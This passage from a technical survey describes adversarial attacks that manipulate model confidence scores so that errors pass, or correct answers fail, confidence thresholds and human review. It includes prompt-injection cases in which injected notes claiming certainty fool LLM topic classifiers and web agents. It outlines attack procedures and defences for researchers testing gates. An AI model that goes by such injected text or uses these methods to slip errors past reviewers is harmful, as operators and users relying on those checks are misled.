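In both cases the change must stay within a budget ε and the model must still predict class k. An underconfidence attack moves the image towards the decision boundary and stops just before it, while an overconfidence attack moves the image away from it. For the photo that the toy classifier classified as a cat with 66.5% confidence, an underconfidence attack might lower the confidence to 46%, with dog at 45%, and an overconfidence attack might raise it to 99.9%.

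Two more attacks raise confidence on some images and lower it on others. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in every correct answer and raises it in every wrong one, so the attacker has to know the true labels. A random confidence attack picks a random target score for each image, which makes the scores meaningless but less extreme.

The highest expected calibration error (ECE) that any of these could cause is easy to work out. Suppose a share q of the answers is correct and there are K classes. Confidence in a correct answer can't fall below 1/K, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most 1 − 1/K for correct answers. For wrong answers it is at most 1. The weighted sum is

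q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

With 100 classes and 88% accuracy, the limit is 0.99.

### What the attacks did to image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on three datasets: CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (larger photos of objects) and German traffic signs. The main version of their attack builds on Square Attack and is black-box, meaning it needs only the probabilities that the model returns. They allowed an L∞ budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and up to 1,000 steps on each of 500 images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, whose accuracy stayed at 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on the traffic signs.

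| Attack | CIFAR-100: average confidence | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: median queries | Signs: average confidence | Signs: ECE | Signs: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | – | 98.0% | 0.019 | – |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 43 | 59.1% | 0.396 | 103 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.029 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 42 | 59.7% | 0.419 | 102 |
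| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 43 | 59.9% | 0.399 | 105 |

The researchers attribute the shortfall from the limit of 0.99 to the number of steps. Their objective probably contributes too, because the attack stops once the top two classes are within 0.01 of each other. Both can still be near 50% at that point, far above the 1% on which the limit is based.

Overconfidence attacks hardly raised the ECE on traffic signs, because a model that is always fully confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, here 2.8%. On CIFAR-100, the Vision Transformer's ECE even fell, from 0.064 to 0.043, because the model had been underconfident before the attack. The attack is still harmful because it raises the confidence of the model's few errors, so a confidence threshold stops fewer of them.

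Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the score by 10 percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. The shape of softmax may explain part of this difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% takes a change of 0.8 in the gap between the logits, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4. From 80%, lowering the score by 10 points takes a change of 0.5 and raising it by 10 takes 0.8. The query counts from 80% were also closer, at 6.5 to lower the score and 9.8 to raise it.

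A white-box version with ten steps of projected gradient descent was weaker than the black-box attack on CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs. Gradient steps large enough to change the confidence quickly also tend to flip the label, so the underconfidence attack randomly dropped 95% of each update.

Detectors caught calibration attacks less reliably than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the AUC of the LID detector fell from 90% for the original Square Attack to 54% for its underconfidence version, and the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 99.8% to 90%. An image whose predicted class never changes probably keeps more of the features typical of that class. But some calibration attacks remained easy to detect. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 97% against overconfidence attacks made with projected gradient descent.

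### Making a network surer of its errors

A system that rejects uncertain answers needs its correct answers to score higher than its wrong ones. If they do, the operator can pick a threshold that separates them, whatever the scores are. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack this ordering directly. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

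1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its own answer.
2. If the answer is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

Five inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model gets three of them right and two wrong.

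| Input | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | Right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | Right | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| D | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| E | Wrong | 0.55 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the system accepts A and B before the attack, which it classifies correctly, and D and E afterwards, which it misclassifies. Overall accuracy is still 60%, and accuracy on each class is also unchanged, because the attack doesn't change any predicted or true labels. In this example, the number of accepted inputs and the average confidence of 0.76 also stay the same.

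To notice the attack, the operator would have to measure the error rate among accepted answers, which requires their true labels. A real attack may be easier to notice. Obadinma's underconfidence attack halved the average confidence on CIFAR-100, and an operator could see that drop without labels.

In selective prediction, a model answers only the inputs it is most confident about, and the share it answers is called the coverage. The next table gives the error rate on those answers as coverage rises.

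| Inputs accepted | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 13% | 71% |

Galil and El-Yaniv use this average, the area under the risk-coverage curve, as their main measure. They tested networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the black-box tests, they computed gradients on ten surrogate networks and used only the predicted label from the target. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.005, just over one brightness level, raised ResNet-50's average from 7.0% to 43.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The surrogates were also ResNet-50 networks, which made the attack more effective. Against EfficientNet-B0, which has a different design, the attack raised the average from 6.9% to 18.5%.

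Under a white-box attack with the same budget, EfficientNet was wrong on nearly all of the 20% of images where it was most confident. The network misclassifies 22% of the images overall, so the attack had moved most of its errors to the top of the confidence ranking.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty were also vulnerable. An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks had an average error rate of 27.9% under a black-box attack with matching surrogates, compared with 6.4% on clean images. A white-box attack on a CIFAR-10 version of SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to reject, raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.7% to 8.3%.

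The attacker has to know which answers are correct, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers might not need labels. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal.

### Graphs and Bayesian models

A graph neural network classifies items using their connections, for example bank accounts linked by transactions. An attacker can only add or remove a connection, not adjust it slightly, and a single change can flip the label. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a straightforward adaptation of Obadinma's underconfidence attack succeeded on 76 of 100 targets.

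They replaced its objective with the distance between the model's probabilities and an even spread over C classes:

Σ p_k log(C × p_k)

With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fully satisfy the older objective because the top two are tied. The new objective is still 0.41 at that point and reaches zero only when each class has a probability of one third. The attack also favours edges that are unlikely to flip the label, tries to restore the label if it flips, and keeps several candidate graphs at each step. It succeeded on all 100 targets and lowered confidence by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 29 for the simpler version.

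The attack was white-box, and the attacker could change only edges attached to the target. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, a model calibrated with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.074 under the simpler attack and 0.135 under the full one. With DCGC, a calibration method that adjusts the weights of the graph's edges, the model was much better calibrated under the full attack, with an ECE of about 0.065.

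Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This is true of the worst case for underconfidence attacks, because pushing every score down to 1/K leaves a gap of accuracy − 1/K. It can't be true in general for overconfidence attacks, because their worst-case ECE is 1 − accuracy, which falls as accuracy rises and is zero for a model that is always right.

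Bayesian models average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network, and some researchers had hoped this would make their uncertainty harder to manipulate. That uncertainty is usually measured by predictive entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked this measure on a small network trained on handwritten digits. On clean images, entropy was low for digits and high for pictures of letters, so a filter could keep the digits and reject the letters.

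The attack estimates the gradient by sampling from the model, then moves the averaged prediction towards an even spread across classes for digits or towards one class for letters. An L2 change of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters. Raising entropy was again easier than lowering it. When Arce and colleagues kept only the lowest-entropy images, the attack sharply reduced accuracy at every level of coverage. They don't report holding the predicted label fixed, so some of the drop may come from digits that the network misread after the attack.

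### Holding a whole written answer fixed

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, ran a much stricter test on models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but had to keep the model's written answer the same, character for character. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for each model on each set.

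The attacks targeted seven readouts, or ways of extracting a confidence score from the model. Some readouts use the probability of the words in the answer. Others are probes (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations), and others measure how stable the answer is when those activations are disturbed.

Here the AUC measures how well a readout ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the median readout had an AUC between 72% and 83% on clean images. An attacker who knew which answers were correct reduced the median to 9% or less in every combination. Of the 84 individual results, 83 fell below 50%.

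An attacker without labels also succeeded by using the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. This removes much of the difficulty that Galil and El-Yaniv described. The AUC fell to between 26% and 46% for the two readouts on which the researchers could test this fairly. The attack works better when the original score is more informative, because exactly reversing a ranking with an AUC of 80% gives an AUC of 20%.

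The single result above 50%, at 52%, came from the model Molmo2-4B on POPE, a set of questions about which objects a picture contains. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting the AUC into two parts:

AUC = w × (AUC on pairs with the same answer) + (1 − w) × (AUC on pairs with different answers)

where each pair is one correct and one wrong answer, and w is the share of pairs with identical wording. For Molmo2-4B on POPE, w was 0.525, and the two parts were 56.7% and 46.7%. The attack could bring the scores of same-answer pairs into overlapping ranges only 36% of the time. For another model on POPE, InternVL3.5-2B, w was similar but the ranges overlapped 99.8% of the time, and the AUC fell to 0.2%.

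The attack could have relied on changing the probabilities of the model's other possible words, which were unconstrained. When the attack also had to keep the full set of next-word probabilities close to the original, 62% of its effect on one probe remained on average. Longer answers gave some protection. With answers of about 90 tokens, the trained probes on two of the four models kept an AUC of about 60%, but the score based on word probabilities still collapsed on all four.

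The researchers then simulated a system that accepts or rejects answers, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, they found that in all 12 combinations, an attack aimed at this system made the answers it accepted less accurate than the full set of answers.

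### What an attacker gains from low confidence

On an accurate model, an underconfidence attack has far more possible targets than an overconfidence attack, because it can target any correct answer, while an overconfidence attack can exploit only the errors the model already makes. The most direct effect of an underconfidence attack is needless rejection, which deprives the user of a correct answer.

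Many rejections at once can overload the people who review them. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and sends 5% of them, or 500, to reviewers. An attacker who pushes a tenth of the remaining cases below the confidence threshold adds 950, nearly tripling the load. Obadinma and colleagues warn that this could slow decisions considerably. If the reviewers can't keep up, or the system has no reviewers and declines these cases, users lose service. This is a forecast based on how such systems work, and neither Obadinma's group nor Dang's reports a real case.

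An attacker can lower a model's confidence to delay action against them. Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster who links an account to both honest and fraudulent ones, so that the model still labels it fraudulent but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%. The system no longer blocks the account automatically, so the fraudster can keep using it until someone reviews the case.

Defences against confident errors can make this attack easier. Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated training makes a network give low confidence to even slightly altered images, so an attacker who wants an image rejected may need only a tenth of the perturbation budget.

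### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives results on CIFAR-100. All the networks are ResNet-50 except the last, a larger one from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
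| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Standard adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Misleading the attacker's queries (AAA) | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| RobustBench network by Rebuffi and colleagues | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

Temperature scaling fits one constant to clean data, so it can't undo changes that differ from image to image. The RobustBench network's expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, but the network was badly calibrated to begin with. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) slightly alters the logits so that an attacker who relies on queries searches in the wrong direction. This may not help against an attacker who can compute gradients.

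Compression scaling, which Obadinma's group designed for this purpose, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six tests. It moves every score into a narrow range near the top of the scale, assuming that an accurate model should be confident. This brings average confidence back towards accuracy but keeps the scores in the same order. In the five-input example, D and E would still rank above A, B and C, so an operator who accepted the top two would still get two wrong answers. A low ECE after an attack therefore doesn't show that selective prediction works again.

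Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured ranking directly and found no readout that was both informative and robust. They trained probes to resist the attack, placing increasing weight on robustness. On Gemma-3-12B and POPE, the probe trained with the least weight on robustness had an AUC of 87% on clean images and 6% under attack. The most robust probe reached 39% under attack, but only 63% on clean images. They trained only the probes and kept the model's weights fixed, so retraining the whole model might do better.

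They also used a second, independently trained model to judge each answer. Its average AUC was 66% on clean images and 57% on images altered to fool the first model. It fell to 48% when the attacker could query the second model's score, and to 29% when the attacker could use its gradients. Keeping the second model out of the attacker's reach therefore helps somewhat. Re-encoding images on a server that the attacker doesn't control also helps somewhat, since JPEG compression at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the scores.

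For Bayesian models, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proposes treating the attacker's change as one more unknown. The defender can average over possible attacks during training, or infer the likely original input when an altered one arrives. The simplest way to infer the original requires storing the whole training set and calculating each attack's probability, and that calculation is often impossible for attacks that take many steps.

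### Certified bounds on confidence

A certificate limits how far any attack within a given distance could move the confidence. Kumar and colleagues derived one in 2020 using randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting scores. The average can change only gradually as the image moves. In the simplest version of this bound, if the smoothed score for a class is s, the score for the same class anywhere within an L2 distance R lies between

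Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method of Kumar and colleagues uses the full distribution of the noisy scores to get tighter bounds.

The range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose σ and R are both 0.25 and a submitted image has a smoothed score of 60%. If an attacker altered it, the original could have scored anything from 23% to 89%. More noise narrows the range but makes the images harder to classify.

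Obadinma and colleagues applied Kumar's method to 100 CIFAR-100 images, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies for each estimate. The lower bounds did not clearly differ between original and attacked images, which suggests that smoothing removed much of the attack's effect. But the smoothed classifier correctly classified only 74% of the original images and 59% of those altered by the underconfidence attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that smoothing seemed to protect vision-language models against transferred attacks but failed against adaptive ones in the cases they tried.

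Emde and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to bound the worst calibration error an attacker could cause over a whole set of inputs. A bound on calibration error doesn't guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Some ability to separate the two is guaranteed if the scores can move only a limited distance, but none of the readouts that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested met this condition.

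## What confident and unconfident errors do in deployed systems

Some deployed systems ignore the confidence score and act on the top class. Others act only when the score is above a threshold, send low-confidence cases to a person, or feed the score into a later calculation.

### Acting on the top class

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers, modelled on published ones, that diagnose diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma. Projected gradient descent with full access to the models reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%, using changes that people could not see. Black-box attacks left accuracy between 0.01% and 37.9%.

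The AUC, here the chance that a diseased image gets a higher disease score than a healthy one, fell from between 86% and 94% to zero. The AUC does not measure how confident the errors were. If every diseased image scores below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, the AUC is zero whether the scores are 0.49 and 0.51 or 0.01 and 0.99. A minimal-distance attack that flipped every image would have produced the same results. For a program that records only the top diagnosis, the AUC is still a fair measure, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis however confident the error was.

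### Acting above a threshold

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product, uses a neural network to score files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight added harmless content from a video game to malicious files. SC Media reported that this raised the score of one version of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) warned that versions before 21 July 2019 would probably mistake such files for benign ones.

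A stricter threshold would not have worked here, because one strict enough to stop a file scoring +999 would also stop almost every harmless program. Biggio's group had argued that a defender can catch a file by moving the threshold a little, but their argument concerned files that barely pass. The network was only part of the product, and the vendor told SecurityWeek that the technique bypassed one of its anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

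A threshold can also make low confidence harmful. An object detector usually discards candidate objects with low scores, so an attacker can hide an object by pushing its score below the threshold, without making the detector mislabel it.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The phishing detector that NIST describes passes uncertain pages to analysts. An invented example shows how this kind of review changes the harm. Suppose an attacker submits 100 inputs and can make the model misclassify 95 of them, 60 with confidence above 0.9. The model classifies the other five correctly with high confidence. One version of the system always acts on the top class. The other sends every case below 0.9 to reviewers, who catch 80% of the errors they see.

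| System | Attack that stops at the boundary | Confidence-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the top class | 95 errors | 95 errors |
| Sends cases below 0.9 to reviewers | 19 errors, 95 reviews | 67 errors, 35 reviews |

With the attack that stops at the decision boundary, all 95 errors go to the reviewers, who miss 19. With the confidence-maximising attack, 60 errors bypass review and the reviewers miss seven of the other 35, so 67 go undetected.

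If the reviewers catch a share r of the errors they review, the first attack leaves 95 − 95r errors and the second leaves 95 − 35r. The difference is 60r, so high confidence helps the attacker more when the reviewers are better. Perfect reviewers would catch every low-confidence error but none of the 60 confident ones.

Reviews also take effort. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of c, the total loss is 19 + 95c for the first attack and 67 + 35c for the second, which maximises confidence. The second attack is therefore worse when c is below 0.8. That is probably the case when the error is a missed tumour, but it may not be when the error is a mislabelled holiday photo.

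Reviewers may also run out of time, in which case a low-confidence attack can do almost as much damage as a high-confidence one. Suppose they can handle only 40 cases and the system acts on the top class for the rest. They then catch 32 of the 95 low-confidence errors, and 63 get through, compared with 67 from the high-confidence attack.

### Feeding the score into a later calculation

An email filter may combine several scores to determine how to handle a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a spam engine that customers commonly run with the company's composite scoring service, so the engine's score alone does not necessarily determine the outcome.

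A simple way to combine two independent sources is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Suppose a car must decide whether a sign is a stop sign or a speed limit sign, and both are equally likely beforehand. A map gives "stop sign" a probability of 90%, which is 2.2 in log-odds. An attacker has altered the sign so that the camera network classifies it as a speed limit sign.

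At 51% confidence, the camera adds only 0.04 to the log-odds of "speed limit", and the combined estimate is still about 90% for "stop sign". At 99.9%, it adds 6.9, and the combined estimate becomes 99% for "speed limit". The attacker must raise the camera's confidence just above 90% to change the outcome, or above 99% if the map gives "stop sign" a probability of 99%. In such a system, the threshold depends on the other evidence, and every increase in confidence gives the error more weight.

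### Confidence that language models state in words

Many commercial language models do not give developers access to their internal probabilities, so developers prompt the model for a numerical confidence score. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can lower that score. They took 200 questions from each of three datasets and asked for confidence in four ways, for example after step-by-step reasoning. Their attacks made small changes to the words or spelling, guided by the resulting confidence score.

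One attack that replaced, swapped or removed words lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Although it targeted only the confidence, it also changed 42% of the answers that had been right. On the larger GPT-4o, it lowered confidence on 38% of questions by 11 points and changed 13% of the right answers.

Some of these changes don't require a skilled attacker. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, Obadinma and Zhu added a string of words chosen to reduce confidence. These words lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words. But the random words still changed 45% of the right answers, not far below the 56% changed by the chosen words.

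Obadinma and Zhu tested models on short texts that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge the sentiment. Accuracy fell, but average stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. This is the most worrying result for a system with a confidence threshold, although Obadinma and Zhu present it as a sign of robustness. The models evidently made many new errors with little loss of confidence, so an attacker who ignores confidence altogether may still get errors past a threshold. The attacks designed for this study only lowered confidence, so they do not show how far an attacker could raise it in a wrong answer.

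### Confidence gates on text classifiers

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes typed decision models, which are newer language models that take a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a single pass. A confidence gate is a threshold on the top option's probability.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested such a gate on systems that sort news articles into four topics. The attack was a prompt injection, in which the attacker hides text in the input to steer the model. In the main test, the injected text was a note falsely saying that editors had filed the article under another topic. A second version also said that this label was certain. The researchers wrote both notes by hand, without querying any of the models.

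They set the gate's threshold using 100 separate clean articles, aiming to stop at most 5% of clean articles. The table covers the three systems they accessed through a provider's interface. "Fooled" is the share of articles that the system assigned to the attacker's topic, and "passed" is the share of those errors that got through the gate.

| System | Plain note: fooled | Plain note: passed | Note claiming certainty: fooled | Note claiming certainty: passed |
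|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the plain note are rough. With only 100 articles to set the threshold, the uncertainty intervals for the share that passed run from 21% to 100% across the three systems. The results for the note claiming certainty are much less uncertain.

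A confidence gate can fail even when confidence has a high AUC. Over five kinds of injected text, errors had lower confidence than clean answers 86% to 90% of the time on four of the five systems tested. As an invented example, suppose 88 of 100 clean answers have a confidence near 1, the other 12 are spread between 0.5 and 0.79, and every error has a confidence of 0.8. The AUC is 88%. If the gate may stop only five clean answers, its threshold must be about 0.6, which stops no errors. Raising the threshold just above 0.8 would stop all the errors, along with 12% of clean answers. In the real test, the thresholds fell between 0.62 and 0.70.

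An attacker can ask a language model for a high score, whereas an attacker who alters an image has to search for pixel changes that raise the score. When Yao and colleagues requested a higher probability in the note, the models returned a higher one.

Checking the answer with a different model did not help either. Given the same altered article, that model chose the attacker's topic for 99% to 100% of the errors caused by the note claiming certainty. Rewording the question gave the same result. Both checks fail because the attacker's text is still in the input.

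The gate could do more harm than good on one system, open-bosun. After a search for the most effective wording, the errors had a median confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers. The AUC was 20%, so the gate would stop clean answers first.

*JevBreak* (2026) gives an example where the exact confidence threshold matters. It tested seven decision models on whether a piece of text was a real login credential. After 15 to 18 queries to each model, the attack found a sentence that made that model answer "placeholder or test". Two versions of Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, gave that wrong answer probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.9 would send both cases to a reviewer, while a threshold of 0.8 would accept both wrong answers.

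### Web agents on poisoned pages

A web agent reads a page and decides what to click. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models on 1,440 synthetic pages. Each page had a few numbers, a simple task such as adding them, and two to four answer buttons. The attacker controlled only a comment from an outsider, which gave either a false answer or a false meaning for the numbers or symbols, depending on the version of the attack.

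The models averaged 91% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026 on clean pages. Average ECE rose to 0.37 with false answers and 0.36 with false meanings, but the models differed widely.

| Model | Clean: accuracy | Clean: ECE | False answer: accuracy | False answer: ECE | False meaning: accuracy | False meaning: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% | 0.02 | 37% | 0.47 | 37% | 0.41 |
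| Jev 1.14 | 96% | 0.02 | 80% | 0.07 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions | 79% | 0.03 | 34% | 0.46 | 45% | 0.12 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% | 0.03 | 43% | 0.47 | 40% | 0.39 |

The newer version of Jev resisted false answers fairly well but did worse than the older version on false meanings. Luna Decisions also lost accuracy on false meanings, but its average confidence fell too, to 55%. When it got a task wrong that it had answered correctly on the clean page, its confidence was 0.8 or more only 16% of the time. For Microsoft Decision-1 with false answers, the figure was 85%.

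Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that raising the threshold does not reliably remove these errors. The counts for Jev 1.13 show what happens to right and wrong decisions as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Clean: right | Clean: wrong | False answer: right | False answer: wrong | False meaning: right | False meaning: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,365 | 75 | 530 | 910 | 527 | 913 |
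| 0.8 | 1,242 | 9 | 228 | 696 | 114 | 586 |
| 0.95 | 1,089 | 2 | 20 | 464 | 33 | 317 |

On clean pages, a threshold of 0.8 keeps 12% of the wrong decisions and 91% of the right ones. On pages with a false answer, the same threshold keeps 76% of the wrong decisions and only 43% of the right ones. Raising it to 0.95 on these pages reduces accepted errors by a third, from 696 to 464, but also removes nearly every right decision, so the error rate among accepted decisions rises from 75% to 96%. The comments were not written to maximise confidence, so an attacker who tried to push wrong decisions above the threshold could probably do more damage.

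A little reasoning greatly improved accuracy. Li's group gave 48 of the tasks to GPT-6 Luna, which shares a base model with Luna Decisions but can reason before it answers. Both models had instructions to weigh outside comments cautiously. GPT-6 Luna used fewer than 30 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer on average and got 96% of the poisoned pages right, compared with 39% for Luna Decisions. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

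This improvement is hard to combine with a gate. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that call a larger model or a person when confidence is low. On a poisoned page, such a system would leave the fast model's most confident errors uncorrected, because it would never send them to the slower model.

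Telling the model to ignore outside information also worked for some models. It cut the attacks' average success rate on Jev 1.13 from 62% to 10%, but only to 42% on Luna Decisions. An agent that summarises a discussion cannot follow this instruction, because it has to read the outside comments. The instruction to weigh comments cautiously made false answers succeed less often on all four models, but it made false meanings succeed more often on three.

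### What published scores give an attacker

An attacker who can only query a system can use its scores to see which changes help. Sometimes the attacker does not need to query the model directly. Until 2019, Proofpoint's email filter put its scores in message headers. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the filter's model. The attacker could then study the copy and write emails that would get better scores from the real filter.

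Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, measured how much a model's stated confidence helps an attacker. Their attack replaces words with synonyms, asks the language model how sure it is after each change, and keeps the change if confidence in the current answer falls. The next table compares this attack with the more successful of two existing attacks that search using only labels. The tasks are general reasoning (StrategyQA), news topics (AG News) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The rows run from the best-calibrated stated confidence to the worst.

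| Model and task | ECE | Success with labels only | Success with stated confidence | Queries per success, labels only | Queries per success, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.049 | 30% | 46% | 20 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 0.122 | 26% | 38% | 77 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 0.126 | 10% | 20% | 83 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.130 | 31% | 39% | 21 | 11 |
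| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 0.138 | 27% | 31% | 153 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 0.154 | 16% | 18% | 184 | 25 |

The attacker's gain in success rate shrinks steadily down the table, from 16 percentage points to 2. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Formento and colleagues' suggestion that asking a model for its confidence may conflict with robustness. Better calibration may make a confidence score more useful to attackers as well as to honest users.

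Scores matter even more to an attacker who wants a confident error. Formento's group tracked a model's score for "negative" as an attack replaced words in a positive film review. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.33, 0.78, 0.94 and 0.97. An attacker who saw only labels would know that the second replacement had changed the answer, but not that a third would take the score past a threshold of 0.9.

Withholding scores makes it harder for users to decide when to trust an answer. This is a small problem if the person who submits the input is not the one who acts on the result. An email filter, for instance, can keep its scores in the operator's logs. The problem is harder to avoid when a company sells access to a model, because its customers need the probabilities to set their own thresholds and an attacker can become a customer. A chatbot may state its confidence to anyone who asks.

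Rounding the scores is a possible compromise. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), which studies attackers who rewrite text while watching Jev's returned probabilities, records those probabilities in steps of 0.01. With two options, a score rounded this way stays at 1.00 until the top option's logit lead falls below about 5.3, so an attacker who starts from a very confident answer would get no guidance at first. Closer to the boundary, though, steps of 0.01 are fine enough for the attacker to see which changes help. Query limits would also have to be strict, because the attack in *JevBreak* needed only 15 to 18 queries.

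### Setting and testing a threshold

A threshold fitted to clean data can guarantee a limit on how often clean inputs are stopped, but not on how many attacks get through. The method that Yao and colleagues used ensures that the gate stops a new clean article at most 5% of the time on average, if the article comes from the same source as the calibration articles.

Even without an attacker, a confidence threshold can miss its target when the data change. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 measures of uncertainty so that each would catch a chosen share of a model's wrong answers. One measure comes from prompting the model to assess whether its own answer is true. On Llama-3-8B, its thresholds missed their targets on trivia questions by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the researchers had set them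 on similar questions, and by 25.5 points when they had set them on maths problems. A prompt that told the model to sound confident also made many of the measures less informative. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that a single typo changed a decision to which a model had given a probability of 0.9999.

The scores also have to vary enough for a threshold to separate them. Yaldiz and colleagues found that a common form of reinforcement learning made models more accurate but left most of their scores close to 1. For a small Qwen3 model on common-sense questions, this training gave 74% accuracy and an ECE of 0.24, compared with 69% and 0.07 for ordinary training on labelled examples. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the model whose scores are less useful for deciding when to ask for help.

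Developers should therefore test a threshold with attacks designed to pass it. For image models, the attack should maximise the probability of a wrong class, as MaxConfidence does. For text, Yao's group recommend testing both handwritten claims of certainty and wording found by an automated search. On the three systems accessed through a provider, the search added little to the handwritten claims. A simple test can be enough to expose a weak threshold, but a threshold that withstands it may still fail against a better attack.

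Results should show errors by confidence level, separately for clean and attacked inputs. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors pass the confidence threshold, and AUC can be high even when the threshold rejects almost nothing. The error rate among accepted answers is also incomplete, because it rose for Jev 1.13 while the number of accepted errors fell. Counts of right and wrong answers at several thresholds avoid all three problems and let each user decide how to weigh errors against reviews.

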